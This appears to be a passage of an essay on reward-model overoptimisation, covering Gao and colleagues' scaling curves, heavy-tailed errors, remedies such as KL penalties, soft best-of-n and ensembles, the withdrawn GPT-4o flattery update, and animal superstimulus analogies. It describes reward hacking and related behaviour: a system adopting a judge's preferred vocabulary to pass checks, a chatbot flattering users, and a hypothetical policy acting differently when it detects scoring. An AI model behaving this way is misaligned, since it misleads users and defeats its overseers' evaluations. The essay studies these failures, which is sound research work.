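| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at about 147 samples. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 samples would do no better than picking it from six. With 24 million samples, the selected answer would be no better on average than the policy's first attempt.

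The table also shows that best-of-*n* moves away from the starting policy slowly. Going from the peak back down to 0.75 takes about 150 times as many samples. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, its KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

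Reinforcement learning also needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to improve the answers or make them worse. In the formulas, the best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at exactly twice the distance of its peak, whatever the constants, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

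### What makes the gold score fall

Gao and colleagues tentatively linked β to extremal Goodhart, where the proxy fails under unusual conditions, and α to regressional Goodhart, a milder kind where the proxy is just noisy. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would have slowed the gold score's rise but not reversed it, so something else must have caused the fall.

Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be optimisation pushing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They had seen policies behave this way in other experiments.

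This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curve and acknowledged that an unusual distribution of errors could also produce a fall. Their interpretation fits well with the steady decrease in β as the proxies got larger, which is expected if larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.

More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation.

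The gold model is the experiment's main weakness. It belonged to the same family of networks as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. It also can't show what happens when human judges reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention an example of this, a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-*n* with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each problem has a known answer, so this evidence does not depend on a gold model, and the fall means that the system got more problems wrong.

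### Errors with heavy tails

The harm from a reward model's errors depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. They study what happens when engineers reward a policy for a high *U* but penalise it for a high KL divergence. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above some size *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

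When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a huge average score while barely changing. Suppose the starting policy produces an answer scoring above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy behaves identically except that it gives such an answer with probability 10/*t*, which contributes at least 10 to its average score. If *t* is 1,000, that is one answer in 100, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08. If *t* is a million, it is one answer in 100,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015.

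With a light tail, the same method requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of a score above *t* is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays close to 10 however large *t* is.

If those enormous scores are errors, optimisation leaves the true value of the answers roughly unchanged, because nearly all of the new policy's answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it need not make the answers worse.

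They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw does not fit this result, which suggests that their proxies' errors were either heavy-tailed or related to the quality of the answers. The second seems more likely. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, its errors are largest on those answers, and padding may also make them worse.

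Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two publicly available reward models were heavy-tailed. The scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a language model. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings of text. A policy that used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

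These tests are some evidence against the heavy-tailed problem in those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests do not show that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't.

### Other shapes of the curve

A flawed reward model does not have to produce a rise and then a fall, because its errors do harm only when they change which answers score highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-*n* picks the same answers it would have picked with the true scores.

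Wahi also argues that the distance from the starting policy does not determine how serious the failure will be. A policy can move far and still be in a region where the reward model is accurate, or move slightly and reach an error. The paper is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models, but it cites a practical case that Wahi had reported earlier. An automatic judge was checking the reasons that a system gave for its decisions when identifying defects. A small change to the system's prompt made it adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

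In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that the true value changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

They state the theorem for any bounded true value, and that is too general. Let the true value of an answer at position *u* in the proxy's ranking be *u* − *u*¹⁰ + *u*¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1. The expected true value of the best of *n* answers is then

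*n*/(*n* + 1) − *n*/(*n* + 10) + *n*/(*n* + 100).

This rises to 0.55 at *n* = 4, falls to 0.45 by *n* = 26 and then climbs towards 1, so it turns twice. An engineer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the possible gain. For best-of-*n*, the four curves do cover every case if the true value itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. This assumption is reasonable for many reward models but needs checking.

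### Penalties and softer selection

The most common remedy is the KL penalty, which reduces the policy's reward in proportion to the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with the penalty got higher proxy scores at any given KL divergence than policies trained without it, but no better gold scores. The penalty mostly made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping it by hand. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

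Stopping early is still useful if one knows when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which finds the best stopping point for best-of-*n* and some related methods. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. Engineers can get the true scores from a better reward model that is too slow to use all the time. Without a trustworthy measure of the truth, HedgeTune can't find the best stopping point.

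A second approach does not always take the top-scoring answer. Soft best-of-*n* picks one of the *n* candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ*r*), where *r* is the candidate's proxy score. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-*n*, and when λ = 0 the scores have no effect.

Khalaf and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-*n* with soft selection, using a deliberately damaged proxy reward. The proxy agreed with the true reward on most of 60,000 answers, but among the top 5 per cent, a higher proxy score meant a worse answer. With 50 samples, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one falls in that range, so ordinary best-of-*n* nearly always picks from it. From about 50 samples upwards, soft selection with a well-chosen λ achieved a true reward about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-*n*.

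The benefit was smaller in a test on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely without selection. Soft selection from 75 candidates added 8 or 9 percentage points at good settings, but most of the gain disappeared when the selection was too soft. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The paper describes the remedy as modest.

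### Ensembles and caution

Reward models trained separately may make different mistakes, so engineers can train several and distrust an answer when their scores for it differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried this in a set-up like Gao's, with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. They scored each answer by its lowest score from any model, or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This practically eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-*n*, but for reinforcement learning they also needed a small KL penalty.

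An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. In "Helping or Herding?", a paper from the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their models differed from the first stage of training than when they differed only in the last stage. But if people's comparisons favour long or flattering answers, every model trained on those comparisons is likely to learn the same preference.

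*From Curiosity to Caution* starts from a similar idea, assuming the worse end of an uncertain estimate, which reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. The paper applies this when the system selects an answer, and reports that its version of best-of-*n* resists the decline while still benefiting from extra samples.

As another remedy, Kwa and colleagues suggest capping the reward so that no single error can be enormous. This prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can cause a new problem when real outcomes are extreme. An AI system that trades shares under a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

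### Fresh labels and retraining

Collecting new human comparisons deals with the problem more directly, because it extends the reward model's training data to cover the policy's new answers. After some optimisation, people compare these answers, and engineers train a new reward model on those judgements before continuing.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that the gold score gains an extra β*d* log *k* if *k* rounds each cover a distance *d*/*k* and each new reward model is as good near its own starting point as the first one was. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at a score of about 1.36 and falls back to zero by *d* = 7.4. Two rounds covering the same total distance reach about 2.56.

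This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for very large *k*, because it would predict unlimited improvement from splitting the same total optimisation into tiny steps. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula with repeated rounds of training.

AI companies had already used the method. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, and reported that this improved the data and the models. However, new feedback corrects only the errors that people notice. If the people judging the answers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more of their feedback will strengthen that preference in the reward model.

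### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a widely used product was excessive flattery by GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version the next day.

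OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 2 May, in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

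Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release check for flattery. It released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add a check for flattery and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when test results and user feedback were good.

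The thumbs-up button was a proxy for how useful an answer was, and the episode shows that optimisation can raise approval while making answers less useful. It is weaker evidence for extremal Goodhart, because people also enjoy flattery in ordinary amounts. The button may therefore have been a poor guide from the start, rather than one that failed only when the model became unusually flattering. The update also changed the mixture of rewards, whereas Gao and colleagues optimised harder for a fixed reward. OpenAI's post gives no reward scores from different stages of training, so it does not show whether a shorter run with the same rewards would have avoided the problem.

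## Where the animal and machine cases match and where they differ

People who compare animals with AI systems often mix up two comparisons. The first likens a gull to a reward model. The gull judges eggs much as the model scores answers, and the giant dummy egg corresponds to an answer that the model scores too highly. The second likens the animal to the AI system that engineers train. Evolution is the training process, and the animal's tastes are goals that served reproduction under old conditions but later stopped serving it.

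Ice cream can illustrate both comparisons, which is probably one reason people merge them. In one, the eater is an evaluator and ice cream is an output that somebody designed to score well. The eater can also be treated as a trained agent whose liking for ice cream is a result of its training.

Some notation helps to separate the two comparisons. Let *f*(*x*, θ) be a network's response to a stimulus *x*, where θ stands for all the network's internal settings. Training changes θ, while a search for a supernormal stimulus keeps θ fixed and changes *x*. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes such a search on image-recognition networks and likens the results to the superstimuli of animal research, because they are simplified, differ from the training images, and strongly activate the network. The first comparison is about searching over *x*, and the second is about what training did to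 θ.

A better reward model would solve the problem in the first comparison, but even a perfect one might not be enough in the second, because a policy could earn the maximum reward throughout training while learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training situations.

### Human tastes as an analogy for AI goals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, use human tastes as an analogy for how AI systems could go wrong. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that enjoying sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, given what they could find, but that the same enjoyment led people to eat badly once they had invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way, because a small mismatch between what a system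 pursues and what its training rewarded will become a large one when the system has more options.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists the book's other examples, including sucralose and sex with contraception. Contraception is the clearest example because it prevents reproduction, which selection favoured. Ice cream, by contrast, may harm people's health without reducing the number of children they have.

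One reply, from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, appears in a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope argues that evolution could not select against people who liked ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment, but developers can penalise an AI system for behaviour they don't want. His point about evolution is the same as Staddon's about oversized eggs, that selection cannot correct a mistake no animal has the chance to make. Pope's reply works for any situation that developers can set up during training, but less well for options that only a much more capable system would have, which are the ones that worry Soares.

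The main published objection is that evolution and training shape different things. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think training is more like human learning than like evolution. In their view, you do get what you train for, just as a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

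Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes evolution as an outer search over brains that do their own learning. What each brain learns is lost when the animal dies, except for anything it can pass on. Engineers instead put most of their computing power into training one large model.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement on the book's website, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. Because the genome is so small, they argue, making people who really were good friends was a simple way for natural selection to make people who looked like good friends, whereas gradient descent can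 fit a huge number of separate patterns of friendly conversation into a model and so has less need to produce a friendly character behind them.

Neither conclusion follows from the difference alone. In the invented network with eight cells for tail length, control over every weight still didn't determine the response to longer tails. Adjusting every parameter gives engineers close control over behaviour on the training inputs, but behaviour on other inputs depends on how wide a range the training inputs cover and how the network generalises from them. The moneylending example doesn't settle this, because the people in it are tested in the same culture that taught them. The eight-cell network also doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs will usually lead to bad behaviour.

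*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. The breeding analogy better describes who controls the process, because a breeder chooses the trait and can change that choice. But selective breeding still has the proxy problem. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems.

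Critics also say the book offers little evidence for extending its argument from human tastes to AI. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the central claim, that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however people train them, "barely justified". Barnett and colleagues say the chapter contains almost no empirical research. In the online supplement they found six lines of evidence, including ChatGPT's excessive flattery after an update, but they argue that all six behaviours are recognisably human rather than alien.

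The flattery case fits the first comparison better. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was a faulty evaluator, which is enough to explain the flattery whether or not the model had acquired any goal of its own, alien or human. The case is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about evolution.

### Five evaluators compared

The first comparison is easier to test, because researchers can examine the evaluator, the stimulus and the outcome separately.

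| Case | Proxy | Goal | What searches for the extreme stimulus | Has anyone measured harm? | How the evaluator can be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy egg | Size, colour, speckling | Surviving chicks | An experimenter | No | Selection, if birds regularly meet such objects |
| Sexual signal | Colour, tail length, extra notes | Successful offspring | Selection on males | Not for the choosing female | Selection on females |
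| Polarised-light trap | Polarised reflection | Young that survive in water | Nothing; people build the surface for other reasons | Yes for dragonflies at oil pools; inferred for mayfly eggs on roads | Selection, or a change to the surface |
| Engineered food | Taste, texture, bulk | Long-term health | Manufacturers competing for sales | Yes, as extra calories and weight over weeks | Learning, or a change to the food |
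| Reward model | Score | Good answers | Training, or picking the best of many samples | Yes, with a gold model or known answers | New human comparisons and retraining |

Sexual signals and reward models are the closest match, because in both the evaluator's responses make the signals or answers it prefers more common. A male with an attractive call leaves more sons who call as he does, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Roads also attract mayflies, but this doesn't lead builders to pave more of them, so a road can match the insects' preference only by accident.

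Evolution and training search at very different speeds, and they can also differ in whether the evaluator changes during the search. Females' preferences can evolve while males' signals do, but a reward model usually stays the same throughout a training run, so the policy gets many thousands of attempts to score well on the same model. Selection on males can come close to this only if females' preferences hardly change for many generations.

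Mistakes can also harm the animals in the table, whereas a reward model is unaffected when it overrates an answer, so any correction depends on people noticing the mistake and acting on it.

Pressure from above can give the people who set a measure a reason to fix it. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade and illustrate it with a firm whose sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make. Staff then cut calls short and sell less. If revenue falls far enough, the firm will go bankrupt, so managers have a reason to fix the measure. An AI company that loses customers over bad answers has the same reason to fix its reward model. But this works only as far as the top-level measure tracks the goal. If customers like flattery, the company will not see the problem in its revenue.

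Correcting the evaluator can also start a new round of exploitation. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill" in pregnancy. Mothers once used one of their own hormones in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the hormone, embryos produced more, and mutations made the embryos' version last longer in the blood. Retraining a reward model could lead to a similar contest, but engineers, unlike evolution, can discard the policy that learned to exploit the old reward model and start again from an earlier one.

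### Which kind of Goodhart failure

A gull's choice of an experimenter's oversized dummy egg can be a purely extremal failure, since nobody gains from the choice and the dummy did not inherit its size from earlier ones. But the label also requires that the size itself causes the harm. A plaster egg cannot show this, because it would not hatch at any size.

A male's signal may also be adversarial, because males that exploit a female's preference leave more offspring, regardless of the effect on her. Such a signal need not be extremal. Many female fish and birds prefer males coloured with carotenoids, pigments that may indicate good condition. John and colleagues report that some male fish make other red or yellow pigments, which may take fewer resources to make, and that some male birds have feather structures that look more colourful without extra pigment. If a male fakes an ordinary shade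 of red, the female sees a familiar value of the cue from an unfamiliar cause.

The road that mayflies mistake for water is harder to classify. Its reflection was well within the range for water, so the failure comes from a new kind of object rather than an extreme value. The reflection from smooth black plastic was slightly beyond that range in one test, which makes the plastic a better candidate for extremal Goodhart. Engineered food can be extremal in its combination of nutrients and texture, and it can also be adversarial when a company profits from getting people to overeat.

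Overoptimisation of a reward model is mainly extremal, with some regressional error. Computer scientists often call an input "adversarial" if a search found it by exploiting a model's errors, but Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category requires another agent with its own goals, which an ordinary training algorithm does not have. If a policy learned to recognise when a reward model was scoring it and behaved differently at those times to protect some other goal, the failure would be adversarial in their sense too.

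Limited resources help explain why extreme values so often come with bad outcomes. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy ignores some of the features that matter. In his example the true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit the choice to points where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

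If *x* and *y* both start at 3, the true value is 6. Spare resources allow *x* to rise to about 3.58 without lowering *y*, which brings the true value to 6.58. After that, *x* can rise only if *y* falls. The proxy reaches its maximum at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, where the true value is only 4.25. The true value therefore rises and then falls, much like the curves that Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

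Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy in such a model drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible value. Neth points out that this need not lower the true value. If the process starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The damage depends on the starting point and on how low the ignored features can go.

A model that assumes a scarce resource suits sexual signals, because a male bird that puts energy into his tail has less for fighting disease. It doesn't suit dummy eggs, since the experimenter gives up nothing to make a bigger one. For a chatbot, the scarce resource might be the length of the answer, if reassuring phrases take up space that useful content could have filled.

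### Does sensory exploitation need its own category?

Sensory exploitation describes how a signal originated, whereas the four Goodhart categories describe how a proxy fails. A female fiddler crab that runs to a male's sand hood for safety may lose nothing, in which case none of the categories applies. When a female does lose, the categories cover most of what happens. She is responding to a stimulus outside the conditions that shaped her response, which is close to extremal Goodhart, and selection favours males that exploit that response, which makes the case adversarial too.

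In a standard extremal failure, the cue tracks the goal within the usual range, but a sensory bias may have formed for a different task. If female guppies first liked orange because it led them to fruit, orange need never have been related to anything about the males. Recording that a cue was borrowed in this way is useful because it suggests a remedy, which is to separate the cue's two uses. Female goodeid fish apparently stopped biting at males' tail bands but remained attracted to them, so selection can make this separation.

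Reward models may also inherit preferences from earlier training. Engineers usually build them from language models that have already learned from a vast amount of text, then train them on human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in that first stage of training, which suggests that some errors come from that stage and not from the human judges. New kinds of comparison could still correct such errors, but more of the same kind might not.

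In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues use the term "proxy exploitation" for an outside party taking advantage of a proxy that others already rely on. Harmless insects do this when they copy the warning colours of poisonous ones. Sensory traps fit this description well, so a separate Goodhart category for them would add little.

### Is a peacock's tail a failure?

Some biologists would leave the sexual signal out of the table. John and colleagues count runaway selection as proxy failure when long tails no longer indicate health. In a commentary on their article, Nonacs objects that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible rather than the healthiest sons. If other females like long tails, a long-tailed mate serves that goal.

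Suppose that 60 per cent of a short-tailed male's sons survive to breed and each survivor fathers 3 chicks, an average of 1.8 grandchildren per son. Only 40 per cent of a long-tailed male's sons survive, but each survivor fathers 10 chicks, an average of 4 per son. A peahen that chose the short-tailed male for his healthier sons would have fewer than half as many grandchildren through them as one that chose the long-tailed male.

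Given Nonacs's objection, researchers would have to count a female's surviving chicks and also her sons' young to show that an exaggerated signal harms her. Counting only her chicks can make a good choice of mate look like a mistake, though it would be enough in the case of an oversized egg.

Nonacs makes a similar objection to another of John and colleagues' examples. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and one observer saw 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that newborns evolved very strong forearms to reach a teat first, at the expense of the rest of the body. Nonacs replies that a newborn that gets a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so selection should favor the best balance between reaching a teat and surviving afterwards.

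In their reply, John and colleagues call Nonacs's view of the peahen "completely valid" but still think the distinction between a useful signal and a self-sustaining fashion matters. They imagine a second island where predators catch every peacock with an above-average tail. That population would waste less energy on tails and be better off on average, even though each female on the first island is right to follow the fashion. They deny that there is one correct goal, so an observer has to specify whose goal they are considering before calling anything a failure.

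Pernu, another commentator, also thinks that failure depends on the observer's point of view. In drug addiction, the person's long-term plans fail while the brain's dopamine system works as it should. He proposes judging such cases from the viewpoint of the wider system that contains both. John and colleagues agree that this works for addiction, but they don't think the wider system's viewpoint should always take priority. A market contains its customers, for example, but they don't think a company's profit should outweigh the wishes of people the company has manipulated into an addiction.

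I would apply the same reasoning to a chatbot.

Training succeeds by the algorithm's standard when it raises the score, and a flattering chatbot may succeed by the company's standard when it keeps people subscribed, but it still fails a user who wanted honest advice. Nonacs's defence of the peahen, whose sons benefit when other females share her taste, has no obvious counterpart here, because a user gains nothing if other reward models would also have overrated a bad answer.

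Pernu also argued that proxy failure requires the thing being judged to adapt to the judge, so a misleading signal alone is not enough. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing "closed" proxy failure, in which optimising the proxy makes it a worse proxy, from "open" failure, in which the proxy is poor for some other reason. Reward-model overoptimisation is closed, while the dummy egg and the road are open. They add that relying more on the proxy may help in open failures. That is doubtful for mayflies, because one that followed polarisation more strictly would be even more likely to choose black plastic over a patchy creek.

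### A simulation with attractive, unsatisfying stimuli

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) used a small simulation to show how engineered stimuli can draw an agent away from what it needs. The agent moves around a grid and has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physiological needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. It always attends to its lowest unmet need. Every need grows again over time, so the agent must keep returning to the cells that satisfy it.

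Each of these cells has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how quickly it satisfies the need. In the supportive version, cells with higher salience also have higher replenishment rates. In the adversarial version, Lehman added belonging cells with high salience and low replenishment to represent things like an addictive social media feed.

In the adversarial version, the agent spent more time at cells and had fewer of its needs met on average. Averaged over 40 runs, this shortfall grew as Lehman lowered the replenishment rate of the added cells.

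In a second experiment, a search process redesigned the grid, starting from the supportive version. It could change the salience, replenishment rate and number of belonging cells. Lehman first rewarded the search for engagement, meaning the time the agent spent at cells. The search produced many cells that were attractive but satisfied the agent slowly. Engagement and met needs both rose at first, and then met needs fell. When he rewarded the search for met needs instead, it produced cells that were both attractive and satisfying, and engagement rose as a by-product.

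Lehman calls the results "intuitive, given the assumptions", and the assumptions do determine most of them. The agent follows a fixed rule of going to the most salient cell it remembers, and it never learns that a cell satisfies it poorly. Salience and replenishment can vary separately, so the search can raise salience while lowering replenishment. Slow replenishment also increases engagement almost by definition, because the agent has to stay longer.

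As an invented example, suppose the agent is 20 units short of belonging and will be hungry again in 15 steps. At an ordinary cell that supplies 4 units a step, it meets this need in 5 steps and has 10 left for esteem. At a cell that supplies 1 unit a step, meeting it would take 20 steps, so the agent has to leave for food before it has finished.

The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce the failure, but not how often people or AI systems meet them. A useful test would be to let the agent remember how well each cell had satisfied it, so it could abandon cells that had satisfied it poorly. The simulation belongs to the first comparison because the agent is a fixed evaluator and the search changes only what it encounters.

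### Predictions that carry over to machines

If nothing shapes a response outside the usual range, as Staddon's account of one-sided selection implies, the response there should vary between populations that evolved separately. Reward models trained separately should likewise disagree most about unfamiliar answers. Coste and colleagues partly tested this with ensembles that relied on such disagreement, and the ensembles' success fits the prediction.

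Peak shift suggests that unrewarded stimuli on both sides of a rewarded one should keep the peak response in place, so a reward model that overrates long answers needs comparisons in which an overlong answer loses. The model must also be able to score a medium length highest. A score that was just a constant times length could not do this, because new comparisons could only change the constant's size or sign. Large neural networks can do it, so for them the missing comparisons are probably the bigger problem. Regular retraining on new answers would supply some of these comparisons, but when Anthropic described its weekly updates in 2022, it did not isolate the comparisons' effect.

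Each extra chuck adds less to the appeal of a túngara frog's call, which also suggests that a response that levels off should limit exaggeration. It does so in the frogs partly because a female often fails to choose the call with slightly more chucks. Whether the same holds for a machine depends on how it uses the score. Best-of-*n* always takes the top answer, however small its lead. Replacing every positive score with its logarithm would create diminishing returns but leave the ranking unchanged, so best-of-*n* would pick the same answer.

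Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is different. If *c* is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of answer A against answer B by

exp((*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)/*c*).

With *c* = 1, scores of 10 and 5 multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by about 148, as do scores of 6 and 1. If the engineer uses the logarithms of the scores instead, the factors are 2 and 6, the ratios of the original scores. The policy then gains much less from raising an already high score, and the KL penalty supplies the opposing pressure that the frogs' brake also needs. A bad answer with a high score would still become more likely, but by less.

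Gao and colleagues did not test this, since they varied the size of the reward model and the amount of training data, not the shape of the score. Khalaf and colleagues came closer by testing soft selection, which makes the choice between candidates less certain, as a female frog's choice is, but does not change the scores.

Costly signalling theory, which biologists still dispute, applies less well to machines. It holds that a signal stays informative if it burdens a weak male more than a strong one, so that only strong males can sustain a large one. A KL penalty lacks this property, because it penalizes an unusually good answer as much as an equally unlikely bad one. A closer counterpart would be a test that is hard to pass without doing the work, such as running a program to see whether it gives the right results.
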